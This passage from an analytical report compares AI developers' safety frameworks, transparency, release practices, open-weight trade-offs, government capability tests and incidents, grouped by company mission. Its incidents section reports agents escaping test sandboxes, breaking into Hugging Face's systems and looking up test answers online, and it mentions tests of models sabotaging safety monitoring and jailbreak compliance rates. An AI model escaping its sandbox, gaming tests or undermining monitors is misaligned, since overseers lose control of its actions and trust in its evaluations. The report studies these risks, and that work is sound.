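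If a missing framework counts as zero, the average SaferAI scores for these 17 companies fall to 10.4% for AGI-mission companies, 15.4% for mixed companies and 4.5% for product-first companies. Product-first companies still rank last, but mixed companies now rank first. The ranking therefore depends on how the analyst chooses to score companies without a framework.

Framework scores are also uncertain for reasons unrelated to mission. Meta got 21% from SaferAI but 5% from AI Lab Watch, a rating site that looks at a wider range of conduct, while Google DeepMind got 20% from both. The ratings also go out of date quickly. SaferAI graded a version of Anthropic's policy that the company replaced in February 2026 with one that weakened its commitment to pause. Several rivals have also weakened theirs.

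A good safety framework may not lead to good conduct either. According to Stelling and colleagues, xAI promised in its framework to share the results of its safety tests, then released Grok 4 without a model card, the document that normally reports them. An early draft of the framework set specific capability thresholds, but the final version left them out. Grok 4's results on cyberattack tests were above the draft's thresholds.

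The comparison may miss the effect of an AGI company's mission on other companies. Anthropic adopted the first of these frameworks in September 2023, and other companies and then governments took up the idea. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* describes such frameworks as a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union. If an AGI company's worries led it to invent a practice that Microsoft, Naver and Cohere later copied, its mission improved safety across the industry. But the comparison would show no difference between the classes, because both would have the practice.

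### Changes since the summer index

Mistral, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba had no published framework on 3 June 2026, though this may have changed since. Mistral, at least, has done some of the things that earn credit in the index. In August it released Shieldstral, a small open model that checks text and images for unsafe content. Mistral's *Introducing Shieldstral* reports that the model outperforms others up to seven times its size.

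Before publishing the weights of Large 4 in October, Mistral gave cybersecurity companies, selected partners and state authorities early access so they could look for dangerous behaviour. They tested a version with weaker moderation and stronger cyberattack abilities, which is closer to what an attacker could make from the published weights. Outside testing before release was one of the practices on which the reviewers had failed Mistral in the summer.

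A framework would add a rule, written in advance, about which test results would stop a release. Without one, outsiders can't tell whether any finding would have stopped Mistral from releasing the weights. Mistral had already told customers it would release them by the end of the month, and it did.

Mistral may also have an unpublished framework. It has signed the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. Under that code, developers of the most advanced models give their frameworks and model reports to the EU's AI Office, according to *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI. The index relies on public documents, so a framework shared only with regulators would not raise Mistral's score.

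### Openness about how models are made

IBM, one of the four product-first companies, is not in the institute's index or SaferAI's study, but it is in the Foundation Model Transparency Index. This project, led by Stanford University, measures how much developers disclose about their data, computing power, models and users. The December 2025 edition covers 13 companies. Besides IBM, three of them sell tools without an AGI goal: Writer, which makes AI for businesses; AI21 Labs in Israel; and Midjourney, which makes an image generator.

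Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025) lists which companies wrote their own transparency reports for the index and which left them to the researchers. This split by type of mission differs from the one for safety frameworks.

| Class | Wrote their own report | Left it to the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| AGI-mission | OpenAI | Anthropic, DeepSeek, xAI |
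| Mixed | Amazon, Google, Meta | Alibaba |
| Product-first | AI21 Labs, IBM, Writer | Midjourney, Mistral |

Three of the five product-first companies took part, compared with one of the four AGI-mission companies. The highest and lowest scores fit the same pattern. IBM came first with 95 out of 100, while xAI and Midjourney tied for last with 14.

The product-first companies that took part all sell to large organisations. A bank or hospital that buys a model may need to show regulators what data went into it, so documentation can help sell a model. Midjourney's customers are mostly individuals, who rarely ask for this information. This suggests that the kind of customer matters more than the absence of an AGI goal, though five companies are too few to be sure.

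Transparency of this sort is only loosely related to frontier risk. A company can describe its training data in full without testing whether its model helps people make weapons. But IBM does very well at the kind of responsibility its customers pay for, which counts against reading the summer index as evidence that product-first companies are careless in general.

### Country, size and capability

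Country and company size could each explain an apparent link between mission and safety. The companies with the highest safety scores are American or American-owned, while most of the product-first companies are small AI developers based elsewhere.

Epoch AI's estimates of developers' compute at the end of 2025 correlate closely with their scores on the summer index. The three developers with the most compute, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, have the three highest scores, and Meta is fourth in both compute and score. The only exception is xAI, which has more compute than the Chinese companies but a lower score than two of them.

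Comparing companies of roughly similar size removes most of the advantage of an AGI mission. Magic and Cohere are both small compared with the leaders, and Magic's framework scored 11% against Cohere's 8%. DeepSeek beat Mistral by 0.14 points on the summer index. The AGI company scored higher in both pairs, but the gaps are much smaller than those between small and large developers.

Capability is harder to adjust for. A developer whose model can find and exploit unknown software flaws has to decide who may use it, while a developer well behind the frontier can postpone that decision. Stronger models therefore tend to come with more elaborate safeguards. If an AGI mission leads a company to build stronger models, capability is part of how the mission affects safety, not a confounder. Adjusting for capability would then hide part of the mission's effect, but not adjusting for it gives companies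 credit for precautions they need only because their models are more dangerous.

Separating these explanations would take several product-first companies with frontier models and budgets like Anthropic's, and none exists.

### Legal duties that ignore mission

Legislators have not used mission to decide which developers need rules. The European Union's AI Act uses training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, providers of models trained with more than 10²³ operations must meet transparency and copyright duties. Above 10²⁵ operations, the law presumes that a model poses systemic risk, and its provider must also assess and reduce that risk.

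California's Senate Bill 53 requires a developer to publish and follow a safety framework if it has trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and if it and its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year. A developer that breaks its framework can be fined up to $1 million per violation. New York has passed a similar law, the RAISE Act, and an Illinois law, SB 315, adds independent audits.

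Mistral is a product-first company, but its Large 4 model is likely to be above the threshold for the strictest European rules, which is 10²⁵ training operations. Mistral trained Large 4 on 3,800 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips. If each chip performed about 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, around 40% of its top speed, the chips would pass the threshold in about a month. A model of that size very probably took longer to train.

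Developers can show that they comply with the law by following the Code of Practice, and the decision to sign it hasn't tracked companies' missions either. The Wikipedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists Anthropic, OpenAI, Amazon, Google, Microsoft, IBM and Mistral among the signatories. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. As of January 2026, Meta was the best-known company to refuse, although its summer score was four times Mistral's. Meta must still comply with the law even though it didn't sign.

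The code also limits how far a company can tailor its safety policy to its customers. Signatories must address four risks by default: loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A company that signed the code and crossed the threshold could not omit loss of control on the grounds that the research is immature, as Cohere did in its framework.

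As these laws take effect, having a framework will become weaker evidence of what a company cares about, because large developers will have to write one. Differences in what companies do beyond the legal minimum will be more informative.

A revenue threshold can also miss a company that aims to build superintelligence. SSI has that goal but sells nothing, so California would not require it to publish a framework however much compute it used. A company with large sales of office software would have to publish one as soon as it trained a big enough model.

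## What release records, model tests and incidents show

A release is better evidence of a company's conduct than a safety framework is. By the time a model is out, the company has decided who can use it, who could test it first and whether anyone can download it. The table covers flagship releases from 2026. "Unclear" does not mean the company skipped the step.

| Release | Class | Country | Weights | Staged or restricted access | Outside testing before release | Published tests for dangerous capabilities |
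|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Mythos Preview (April) | AGI-mission | United States | Closed | Selected organisations only | Yes, including governments | Yes |
| Anthropic, Fable 5 and Mythos 5 (June) | AGI-mission | United States | Closed | Fable for everyone, Mythos for trusted partners | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra (September) | AGI-mission | United States | Closed | Selected organisations first, paying users within days | Yes | Yes |
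| OpenAI, GPT-6.2 Astra (November) | AGI-mission | United States | Closed | Unclear | Yes | Yes |
| Google, Gemini 4 Argon (October) | Mixed | United States and United Kingdom | Closed | Unclear | Unclear | Yes, at least for sabotage of monitoring |
| DeepSeek, V4 Pro (April) | AGI-mission | China | Open | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |
| Z.ai, GLM-5.3 (August) | AGI-mission | China | Open, after a delay | Some hacking features for vetted partners only | Unclear | Yes, for cyberattacks |
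| Moonshot, Kimi K3.1 Pro (October) | AGI-mission | China | Open, after 12 days | Hosted version first | None reported | Yes, for cyberattacks |
| Alibaba, Qwen4-Max (November) | Mixed | China | Closed | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |
| Mistral, Large 4 (October) | Product-first | France | Open | Hosted version first | Yes | Unclear |
| Amazon, Ergo (December) | Mixed | United States | Open | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |

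Three of the five AGI-mission companies in the table published their flagship's weights, as did one of the three mixed-mission companies and the only product-first company. The three AGI-mission companies that did so were DeepSeek, Z.ai and Moonshot, while Anthropic and OpenAI did not. Mistral and Amazon were the other two publishers. Country predicts release practice slightly better than mission does, since three of the four Chinese companies published their flagship's weights and only one of the four American companies did. OpenAI has also released a smaller open-weight model, gpt-oss, while keeping its flagship's weights closed.

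Commercial position may matter more than either. A company with a leading model can charge for access, while one that is behind can win users by giving its model away. Amazon fits this pattern. Its Ergo model passed 65% of the tasks in Amazon's own coding test, against 85% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, according to The Rundown AI's *Amazon's Ergo targets fast, cheap AI with open weights* (2026). Alibaba fits it too, because it did not release the weights of a model that it says rivals those of Anthropic and OpenAI, according to Bloomberg's *Alibaba Unveils New Flagship AI Model in Riposte to US Rivals* (2026). Moonshot is harder to explain this way. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* reports a score of 65.7% on a test of coding agents, just behind Opus 5.5's 66.4%, yet the company published the weights.

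The clearest difference in the table is in documentation. Anthropic and OpenAI publish long model cards, which they call system cards. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes evaluations by the UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and by Apollo Research, a company that tests models for deception. Google's *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (2026) reports tests designed to get the model to sabotage safety monitoring.

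Outside testing can change what a company releases. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, received GPT-6.2 Astra 22 days before its launch. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) states that, with OpenAI's separate biological filters switched off, an early version rarely refused requests for help evading the checks meant to catch dangerous orders. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied a version that refused every such request. The versions with full safeguards had refused throughout, so the fix added a second layer of protection. Mistral also gave outsiders early access to Large 4, so a company doesn't need an AGI mission to give it.

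### What open weights change

A company that hosts its own model can run classifiers, which are separate AI systems that detect dangerous requests and stop the model from answering them. Someone who downloads the model's weights can run it without the classifiers. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) noted in its assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2 that users who host an open-weight model themselves can get around its safeguards, no matter how well those safeguards resist clever prompts.

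A company also can't recall an open model. On 12 June, three days after Anthropic launched Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the US government ordered it to suspend foreigners' access to them over national security concerns, according to DW. Anthropic took the models offline, and it restored Fable 5 worldwide on 1 July after the government lifted the order. If Anthropic had published the weights, it couldn't have stopped other people from running their copies.

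Some open-weight models spread less widely than others, though. CAISI found that Moonshot's earlier Kimi K2 Thinking had less than 5% as many downloads in the month after its release as gpt-oss had. A model's size also limits its spread. Even at half a byte each, Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion parameters would take up 1.4 terabytes, about the combined memory of ten Nvidia H200 chips. A criminal could rent that much hardware but is unlikely to have it at home.

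One argument for open weights is that outsiders can inspect the model independently. CAISI ran DeepSeek V4 Pro on rented chips under its own control, so it didn't need DeepSeek's permission or have to rely on the company's description of the model. Outsiders can also study an open model's internal workings and keep using a fixed version that the developer can't change or withdraw.

The other main argument is about power. Baptista and Chen report that Z.ai presented GLM-5.3 as a challenge to the restricted access to Mythos. Z.ai argued that small security teams and open-source developers should have advanced defensive tools, and that a few closed-model companies shouldn't control them. Companies with different missions also support openness. In July, 25 companies signed an open letter urging Congress not to restrict open models prematurely, according to *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report*.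 The signatories included Microsoft and Meta, which are mixed companies, and IBM and Nvidia, which are product-first. Nvidia has a commercial reason to sign, since it gains chip customers when more companies run their own models.

Opponents of open models also have commercial interests. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, warned in August that open models with near-leading hacking skills would probably "significantly accelerate the threat landscape". OpenAI sells access to a competing model, but that doesn't make the warning wrong.

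Much of the disagreement is about timing. If open models stay behind closed ones, defenders can use the closed models to find and fix flaws before attackers get similar abilities without safeguards. UK AISI found that GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, performed about as well on narrow hacking tasks as Claude Opus 4.6, released in February. A four-month lead helps a company that can update its software overnight, but not a hospital that takes a year to replace its systems.

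A company that publishes its model weights could reduce the danger of concentrated power while increasing the dangers of misuse and loss of control. People who weigh those dangers differently will disagree even if they accept the same facts.

### Why Anthropic restricted Mythos

Anthropic held back an early version of Mythos Preview for 24 hours to check that it wouldn't damage the company's systems, the first time it had done such a review, and then began using the model internally on 24 February 2026. In testing, the model found previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers and exploited them without human guidance. Anthropic concluded that the same skills could speed up attacks if everyone had them, and in April it gave the model to selected organisations for defensive work only.

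Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* names 11 outside launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits and $4 million in donations to open-source security groups.

Two months later, Anthropic released the next version of the model to everyone as Fable 5 and, with some safeguards lifted, to trusted partners as Mythos 5. When Fable's classifiers detect a request about hacking, biology, chemistry or copying the model's abilities, a weaker model answers instead. Anthropic said this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions. Participants in its bug bounty programme spent over 1,000 hours without finding a universal jailbreak, a method that reliably gets past all the safeguards, but UK AISI made progress towards one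 in a brief test. Anthropic also began keeping business customers' data for 30 days to look for attacks spread over many requests, which some customers may dislike.

This release strategy addresses all three parts of frontier risk. Mythos added a lot of capability, so Anthropic first limited its spread and then widened access once it had stronger safeguards. Anthropic gave up some sales to do this, which makes the decision better evidence of what the company cares about than its mission statement. It may have given up fewer sales than it seems, because partners paid for use beyond their credits and Anthropic has had trouble getting enough compute for its existing customers.

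Anthropic's system card also says that its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, did not require the company to withhold the model. The most visible act of restraint in the release table was therefore a choice by the company's leaders, not something a written rule required. They could have released the model without breaking the policy. Studies that grade safety frameworks would miss this decision.

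The mission may have influenced the decision, since Anthropic was founded by people who worried about such capabilities. But the decision also depended on what the model could do. Anthropic had sold Opus 4.6, its previous best model, to the public two months earlier under the same mission.

OpenAI's releases followed a similar pattern. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* classes Astra as the company's first model with "Critical" cybersecurity capability, meaning it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems if it has the right tools and access. OpenAI's framework requires stronger safeguards for models with this rating. But OpenAI restricted access for only days before it started opening the model to all paying users, according to its *GPT-6 Astra*. The shorter wait doesn't prove that OpenAI was less careful, because Astra came five months after Mythos Preview, and by then safeguards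 had improved and defenders had fixed some flaws.

### What Moonshot removed from Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot found that its models got better at hacking with more training after the initial stage, even though it hadn't set out to build a hacking tool. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) reports that Moonshot attributes some of the skill to security material mixed into general training data and some to security tasks in reinforcement learning, where a model practises tasks and training rewards its successes. Moonshot removed security-related data from both stages and kept the general coding tasks.

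It then measured the effect on an internal test based on recently disclosed flaws in real software, such as the Linux kernel. The model received the program, its source code and a short hint, and had three attempts to take control of the program. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, gives the scores:

| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, released in July | 33.3% |
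| K3.1 Pro with the security data removed (the released version) | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, another open model | 85.7% |
| K3.1 Pro without the removal | 90.5% |

Without the removal, the score would have risen by 57.2 points from one model to the next. The removal reduced that gain by 9.5 points, about a sixth. The released model failed twice as many tasks as the unfiltered one, but it still solved more than twice as many as K3. General coding skill seems to account for most of the hacking skill, and Moonshot couldn't remove general coding skill without ruining the product.

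Filtering a model's training data leaves less skill for an attacker to recover than training the model to refuse, because a model that refuses still has the skill. An attacker could train the filtered model to regain the skill, but would need data, expertise and chips.

AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) reports that Moonshot's stated aim was to avoid publishing weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". This standard allows more dangerous open releases each time the best closed model improves. It also ignores whether attackers can use the models being compared. An attacker can't get Mythos and would have to get past Fable's classifiers, so an open model weaker than both could still be the most useful one available.

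The comparison with DeepSeek is more favourable to Moonshot. An unfiltered K3.1 Pro would have done better on this test than DeepSeek's open model, whereas the released version did slightly worse. If those scores are a good guide, the removal kept Moonshot from giving attackers much that they couldn't already download. But Moonshot ran all the tests itself and published the comparison to promote its release.

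A week before the launch, China had proposed export controls on AI tools for creating malware and finding flaws. The filtering happened during training, so the proposal can't have prompted it, but Moonshot may have known that such a proposal was coming.

Moonshot's mission was the same in July, when it released K3 without announcing any such removal. Z.ai published GLM-5.2's weights in June but delayed those of GLM-5.3 in August because of cybersecurity risk. According to eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*, Z.ai also reserved sensitive exploit features for vetted security partners. Both companies became more careful within a few months, as their models became better at hacking. Anthropic also became more careful with Mythos. Because each of these comparisons is within one company, mission, country and leadership stay constant. They are therefore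 stronger evidence about the effect of capability than a comparison of Anthropic with Mistral is about the effect of mission.

This evidence doesn't rule out that a company's mission affects how it responds once its model becomes dangerous. The closest example of such a response from a product-first company is Mistral's early access for security companies.

### Government tests of DeepSeek and Kimi

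CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 on nine benchmarks covering hacking, software engineering, science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. It chose the benchmarks before seeing any results and reproduced one of DeepSeek's own scores to check that it was running the model properly. These are six of the nine results, with two American models for comparison:

| Benchmark | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
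|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking challenges (CTF-Archive-Diamond) | 71% | 46% | 32% |
| Rewriting software in another language (PortBench) | 78% | 60% | 44% |
| Abstract puzzles (ARC-AGI-2) | 79% | 63% | 46% |
| Fixing software bugs (SWE-Bench Verified) | 81% | 79% | 74% |
| Science questions (GPQA-Diamond) | 96% | 91% | 90% |
| Mathematics competition (SMT 2025) | 99% | 94% | 96% |

DeepSeek did nearly as well as the American models on older public tests. It did much worse on PortBench and the abstract puzzles, whose questions are not public, and on the hacking challenges, where CAISI estimated its score from only some of the tasks. By DeepSeek's own figures, V4 was about two months behind the leading models, but CAISI (2026) estimated the gap at about eight months.

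To combine the benchmarks into one number, CAISI treated models like students sitting an exam. Each model *i* has an ability, *θᵢ*, and each task *j* has a difficulty, *dⱼ*. The chance that the model solves the task is:

*pᵢⱼ = 1 / (1 + e^(dⱼ − θᵢ))*

CAISI estimated each model's ability and each task's difficulty from the results, then put ability on a scale where 400 extra points multiply the odds of solving a task by ten. GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800. This 460-point difference multiplies the odds by about 14, so GPT-5.5 should solve about 93% of tasks that DeepSeek solves half the time.

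In July, UK AISI and CAISI jointly tested the hacking skills of Kimi K3 after its launch but before the planned release of its weights. They used two main tests:

- **ExploitBench** has 41 tasks based on real flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. K3 scored 32% and never reached the most serious outcome, running its own code on the target. The best American models reached it on 20 of the 41 tasks on average.
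- **The Last Ones** is a simulated attack on a company network, with 32 steps that would take a human expert about 20 hours. K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. It completed the attack in one of ten attempts, while the two most capable models did so in six and seven.

UK AISI / CAISI (2026) concluded that K3 could attack small, poorly defended company systems by itself if someone told it to and gave it initial access. The tests used a simulated network with no defenders, so a real attack would usually be harder. K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting any of this work. The testers had switched off the American models' safeguards, so the scores compare the models' capabilities, not what a member of the public could get them to do.

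Other developers and testers have published ExploitBench scores since. Their methods differ, so only large gaps are meaningful.

| Model | Release (2026) | Weights | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | June | Open | 24% |
| Mythos 5 | June | Closed | 78% |
| Kimi K3 | July | Open | 32% |
| GLM-5.3 | August | Open | 54% |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | Closed | 100% |

Every developer in this table has an AGI mission, yet their models' scores range from 24% to 100%. The best open-weight score more than doubled in two months. An AGI mission is therefore a weak predictor of how much dangerous capability a company can add, and a regulator that relied on it would treat GLM-5.2 and Astra alike.

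DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai, the Chinese developers in these government tests, also have AGI missions, so the tests compare AGI-mission companies with one another. CAISI has focused most on Chinese models, probably for national security reasons, and less on Mistral.

### Safety benchmarks and risk monitoring

The Future of Life Institute's 2026 index includes a product-first company. The index used Stanford's HELM Safety and HELM AIR benchmarks, TrustLLM, and a set of benchmarks from the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit. Stanford's two benchmarks mostly measure whether a model refuses harmful requests. The requests in HELM AIR cover risks named in government rules and company policies, from fraud to weapons.

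Openness alone doesn't seem to explain why Mistral and DeepSeek did so badly on these benchmarks. Alibaba has also published many models, and it did better than the Future of Life Institute's reviewers had expected.

Refusal tests alone are also a poor measure of frontier risk. A weak model that agrees to help with a weapon may give useless instructions, while a strong model that refuses 99% of the time may give useful ones the other 1% of the time. Concordia AI, an AI safety organisation in Beijing, therefore scores dangerous capability and safeguards separately on its Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform, then combines the scores. The result is roughly capability multiplied by the share of dangerous uses that safeguards miss. The platform covers cyberattacks, biological and chemical risks, and loss of control.

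CAISI's tests of GLM-5.2 show why a single safeguard score can be misleading. The model blocked fewer sensitive biological questions than American models did, but it appeared harder to jailbreak than the other Chinese open-weight models CAISI tested.

### What incidents reveal

The incidents that have brought AI companies the most lawsuits and public anger are mostly product harms. Families have sued OpenAI and Google over suicides, alleging that chatbots encouraged or affirmed users' wish to harm themselves. Character.AI, a companion-app company, faced similar suits over the deaths of minors. OpenAI has an AGI mission, Google has a mixed one, and Character.AI sold entertainment. All three companies' products had long, personal conversations with vulnerable people.

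xAI's Grok is another example. In late 2025 and early 2026, people used it to make sexualised images of real women and children without their consent. The harm was serious, and xAI could have prevented much of it with ordinary content filters. But image generators well behind the frontier can do the same thing, so the episode reveals more about xAI's care with its products than about how much frontier capability it adds. It still counts against the idea that an AGI mission makes a company careful.

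Cyberattacks are more relevant to frontier risk because better models make them easier. Anthropic reported in November 2025 that a group it linked to the Chinese state had used Claude in attempts to break into about 30 organisations, with Claude carrying out most of the work. Anthropic discovered this because it monitors how customers use Claude. Mistral or DeepSeek could not have detected the same group running one of their models on its own computers, so the lack of such reports about open models is weak evidence that attackers don't use them.

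In several incidents in 2026, models went beyond the limits their testers had set. OpenAI's test agents escaped from a hacking exercise and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. During a security test in Britain, Kimi K3 got onto the internet through a mistake in the test's set-up and looked up the answers. Unlike agents from Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI, K3 didn't try to hack anything once online, according to Semafor's *Chinese AI model breaks through constraints* (2026).

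These cases are directly relevant to loss of control, although none came close to a catastrophe. OpenAI built a new test after the Hugging Face incident to see whether a model given a difficult or impossible task would go beyond its authorised target. Without its usual safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time, while GPT-6 Astra never did. Only a company with capable agents, or outsiders who test them, can have this kind of incident. A developer that never tests its models for hacking will have fewer recorded incidents than one that does.

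Severe harm linked to military use may involve neither misuse by an outside attacker nor loss of control of a model. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers criticised Anthropic over its reported link to a strike on a school that killed many children. Amodei said he didn't know how the military had used the system, but that a human had made the final decision. Mission doesn't distinguish the companies here either, since Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and Mistral have all sought defence work.

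Comparing companies by incident count would be misleading because the count rises with the number of users. Suppose two chatbots each cause one serious incident a year per million users. The one with 800 million users would have 800 incidents and the one with 20 million would have 20, although both are equally safe per user. OpenAI would probably have more lawsuits than Mistral even if ChatGPT were the safer product.

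Publicity adds to the bias. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, runs a monitor that uses AI to build incident records from news coverage. It includes *Chinese AI Model Kimi K3 Escapes UK Cybersecurity Sandbox* (OECD, 2026), even though the escape caused no direct harm. A similar escape by an obscure company's model might never reach the news. Counting incidents per user would help with product harms, but nobody knows how many people use a model after downloading its weights, and a single user could cause a catastrophe.

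## Companies that changed direction

A company that changes its stated aim can be usefully compared with its own past, because its country and main business usually stay the same. If missions drive conduct, a company that adopts superintelligence as its aim should start buying more compute and perhaps publish more about safety. A company that gives up on AGI should do the opposite.

One weakness of this comparison is that a single event, such as a new contract, a takeover or a rival's breakthrough, could change both a company's stated mission and its conduct. The new mission would then not have caused the new conduct. The order of events helps a little, because a mission can't have caused a spending plan that came before it, unless executives already held the aim privately.

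Conduct was also changing across the whole industry. Meta adopted superintelligence as a goal in 2025, and its planned capital spending for 2026 was up to about twice what it spent that year. Alphabet, whose goals did not change, planned a slightly larger proportional increase, so Meta's increase is weak evidence that the new goal affected its spending.

### Microsoft's contract with OpenAI

For years Microsoft trained only modest models of its own, which fitted its customer-focused mission but was partly due to a contract with OpenAI. Goldman and Kahn report in *Microsoft, freed from relying on OpenAI, joins the race for ‘superintelligence’* (2025) that the contract barred Microsoft from doing its own AGI research and capped the computing power it could use to train a model. Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, told them that this was "a big limitation" for a company of Microsoft's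 scale.

On 28 October 2025, Microsoft and OpenAI announced new terms that let Microsoft pursue AGI alone or with other partners. Nine days later, Microsoft announced a superintelligence team. In *Towards Humanist Superintelligence*, Suleyman (2025) described the team's goal as very advanced AI that stays under human control, tends to specialise in particular fields and has limited autonomy. He gave medical diagnosis as an example and rejected "narratives about a race to AGI".

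He sounded less restrained in an interview about the launch. Axios' *Microsoft launches "Humanist Superintelligence" push* quotes him as saying "We are accelerationists." He also said Microsoft was pursuing recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build better ones. He expected the team to need "a good year or two" to produce frontier models.

In June 2026 Microsoft launched seven in-house models for reasoning, coding, images, speech and transcription. The main one, MAI-Thinking-1, is a medium-sized reasoning model that Microsoft trained from scratch. In Microsoft's blind tests, people preferred it to Claude Sonnet 4.6, a mid-range Anthropic model. MAI-Thinking-1 was still well short of the frontier, since Anthropic released Fable 5 a week later. But Suleyman said Microsoft had to be able to train its own models "at the absolute frontier" (Jungco, 2026, *Microsoft AI CEO*).

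Microsoft began doing things the contract had prevented. It had a new cluster of Nvidia GB200 chips running by November 2025, although Suleyman wouldn't tell Fortune how many chips the team had. In June he promised a rapid increase in compute over the following year. Microsoft also began letting developers adjust the weights of its models, which isn't the same as publishing them.

The safety documents changed less. Microsoft published its safety framework in February 2025, while the contract still applied, and added safety and technical reports for the new models in June 2026.

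Suleyman has a reason to blame the contract, since it excuses Microsoft for being behind. Microsoft also had access to OpenAI's best models, so it had less need to build its own. Still, Goldman and Kahn report that by November 2025 Microsoft AI had been working towards self-sufficiency for about a year. Microsoft therefore seems to have had the ambition before the contract changed, although it announced a superintelligence goal only afterwards. Its customer-focused mission in 2024 reflected a temporary contract term rather than a preference for restraint.

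### Cursor's move from application to frontier model

Anysphere, an American start-up, makes the coding application Cursor. It has never had an AGI mission, and it built its business on models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, according to TechTalks' *Why Cursor’s custom coding LLM challenges AI giants* (2025). In October 2025 it released Composer, its first coding model. Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, noted that a Cursor researcher avoided saying whether Composer was built on another company's open weights. Anysphere later built versions of Composer on Moonshot's open weights.

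Each version took more computing power. Composer 1.5 used over 20 times as much reinforcement learning as the original, and Cursor also continued the base model's general training for Composer 2. In April 2026 Cursor said it had been "bottlenecked by compute" and announced that it would train models on Colossus, the xAI data centre complex that SpaceX now owned. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* reports that the deal allowed SpaceX to buy Cursor for $60 billion or pay $10 billion for their joint work. SpaceX chose to buy Cursor in June and completed the purchase in August.

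Cursor had a good commercial reason to want its own model, one that didn't depend on believing in AGI. IDC's *SpaceX, Cursor, and the Race to Build the Best Coding LLM* (2026) points out that Anthropic and OpenAI supplied many of the models in Cursor while selling coding tools that competed with it. Cursor had annual revenue of nearly $2.6 billion, but the more its customers used it, the more it paid its rivals.

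IDC made the case for a product focus, arguing that Cursor could now beat the big laboratories by training only for code. But in the same week, Cursor's chief executive, Michael Truell, said that its next model was for general use. Zhidongxi's *刚被马斯克收购，Cursor甩出1.5万亿参数“核弹* (2026) reports that the model had 1.5 trillion parameters and that the companies trained it from scratch on more than 100,000 chips. The Decoder's *Cursor announces its own AI model, a new Git platform* puts its compute at ten to twenty times that of earlier Cursor models.

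The model almost certainly shipped as Grok 4.5, which SpaceXAI released on 8 July. Bao, in *SpaceX与Cursor最快本周三发布联合AI模型，剑指Opus 4.8及GPT-5.5*, links the model Truell had described to the joint release planned for that week. Reports of the hardware differ slightly. Fan (2026), in *SpaceX联手Cursor发布Grok 4.5*, reports tens of thousands of Nvidia GB300s, but each GB300 unit contains two processors, so both figures could be right.

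Cursor's share of the work on the model is less clear. SpaceXAI describes Grok 4.5 as the first of a family of models from both companies, but mentions Cursor's data only as "supplemental training". Musk called Grok 4.5 "an Opus-class model", meaning comparable to Anthropic's Opus models, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). On SWE-Bench Pro, a test of difficult software repairs, it scored 64.7%, behind Opus 4.8's 69.2% and Fable 5's 80.4% but ahead of GPT-5.5's 58.6%.

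So a company with no AGI mission went from its first coding model to a share in a near-frontier general model in just over eight months. Moonshot's open weights helped the company get started, and SpaceX supplied compute that it couldn't have bought quickly elsewhere.

### Safety documents for Grok 4.5

SpaceXAI launched Grok 4.5 without a model card, as Forkast noted at the time, and published one six days later. This was still an improvement on July 2025, when the lab released Grok 4 with no safety report (Nolan, 2025, *Elon Musk released xAI's Grok 4 without any safety reports*).

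xAI's *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (April 2026) set out to assess the model's safety under two headings, malicious use and loss of control. SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.5 Model Card* (July 2026) mainly describes what the model can do, which it gives as its primary purpose. It has no loss-of-control section, although it does include tests of honesty and of whether the model flatters users.

Grok 4.5 scored 65.5% on the Virology Capabilities Test, which covers practical laboratory problems. Expert virologists averaged about 22% when the test's creators gave it to them. SpaceXAI nevertheless says the model's biological and chemical knowledge is below the company's threshold for concern. When testers used jailbreaks, the model complied with 0.73% of the requests it should have refused.

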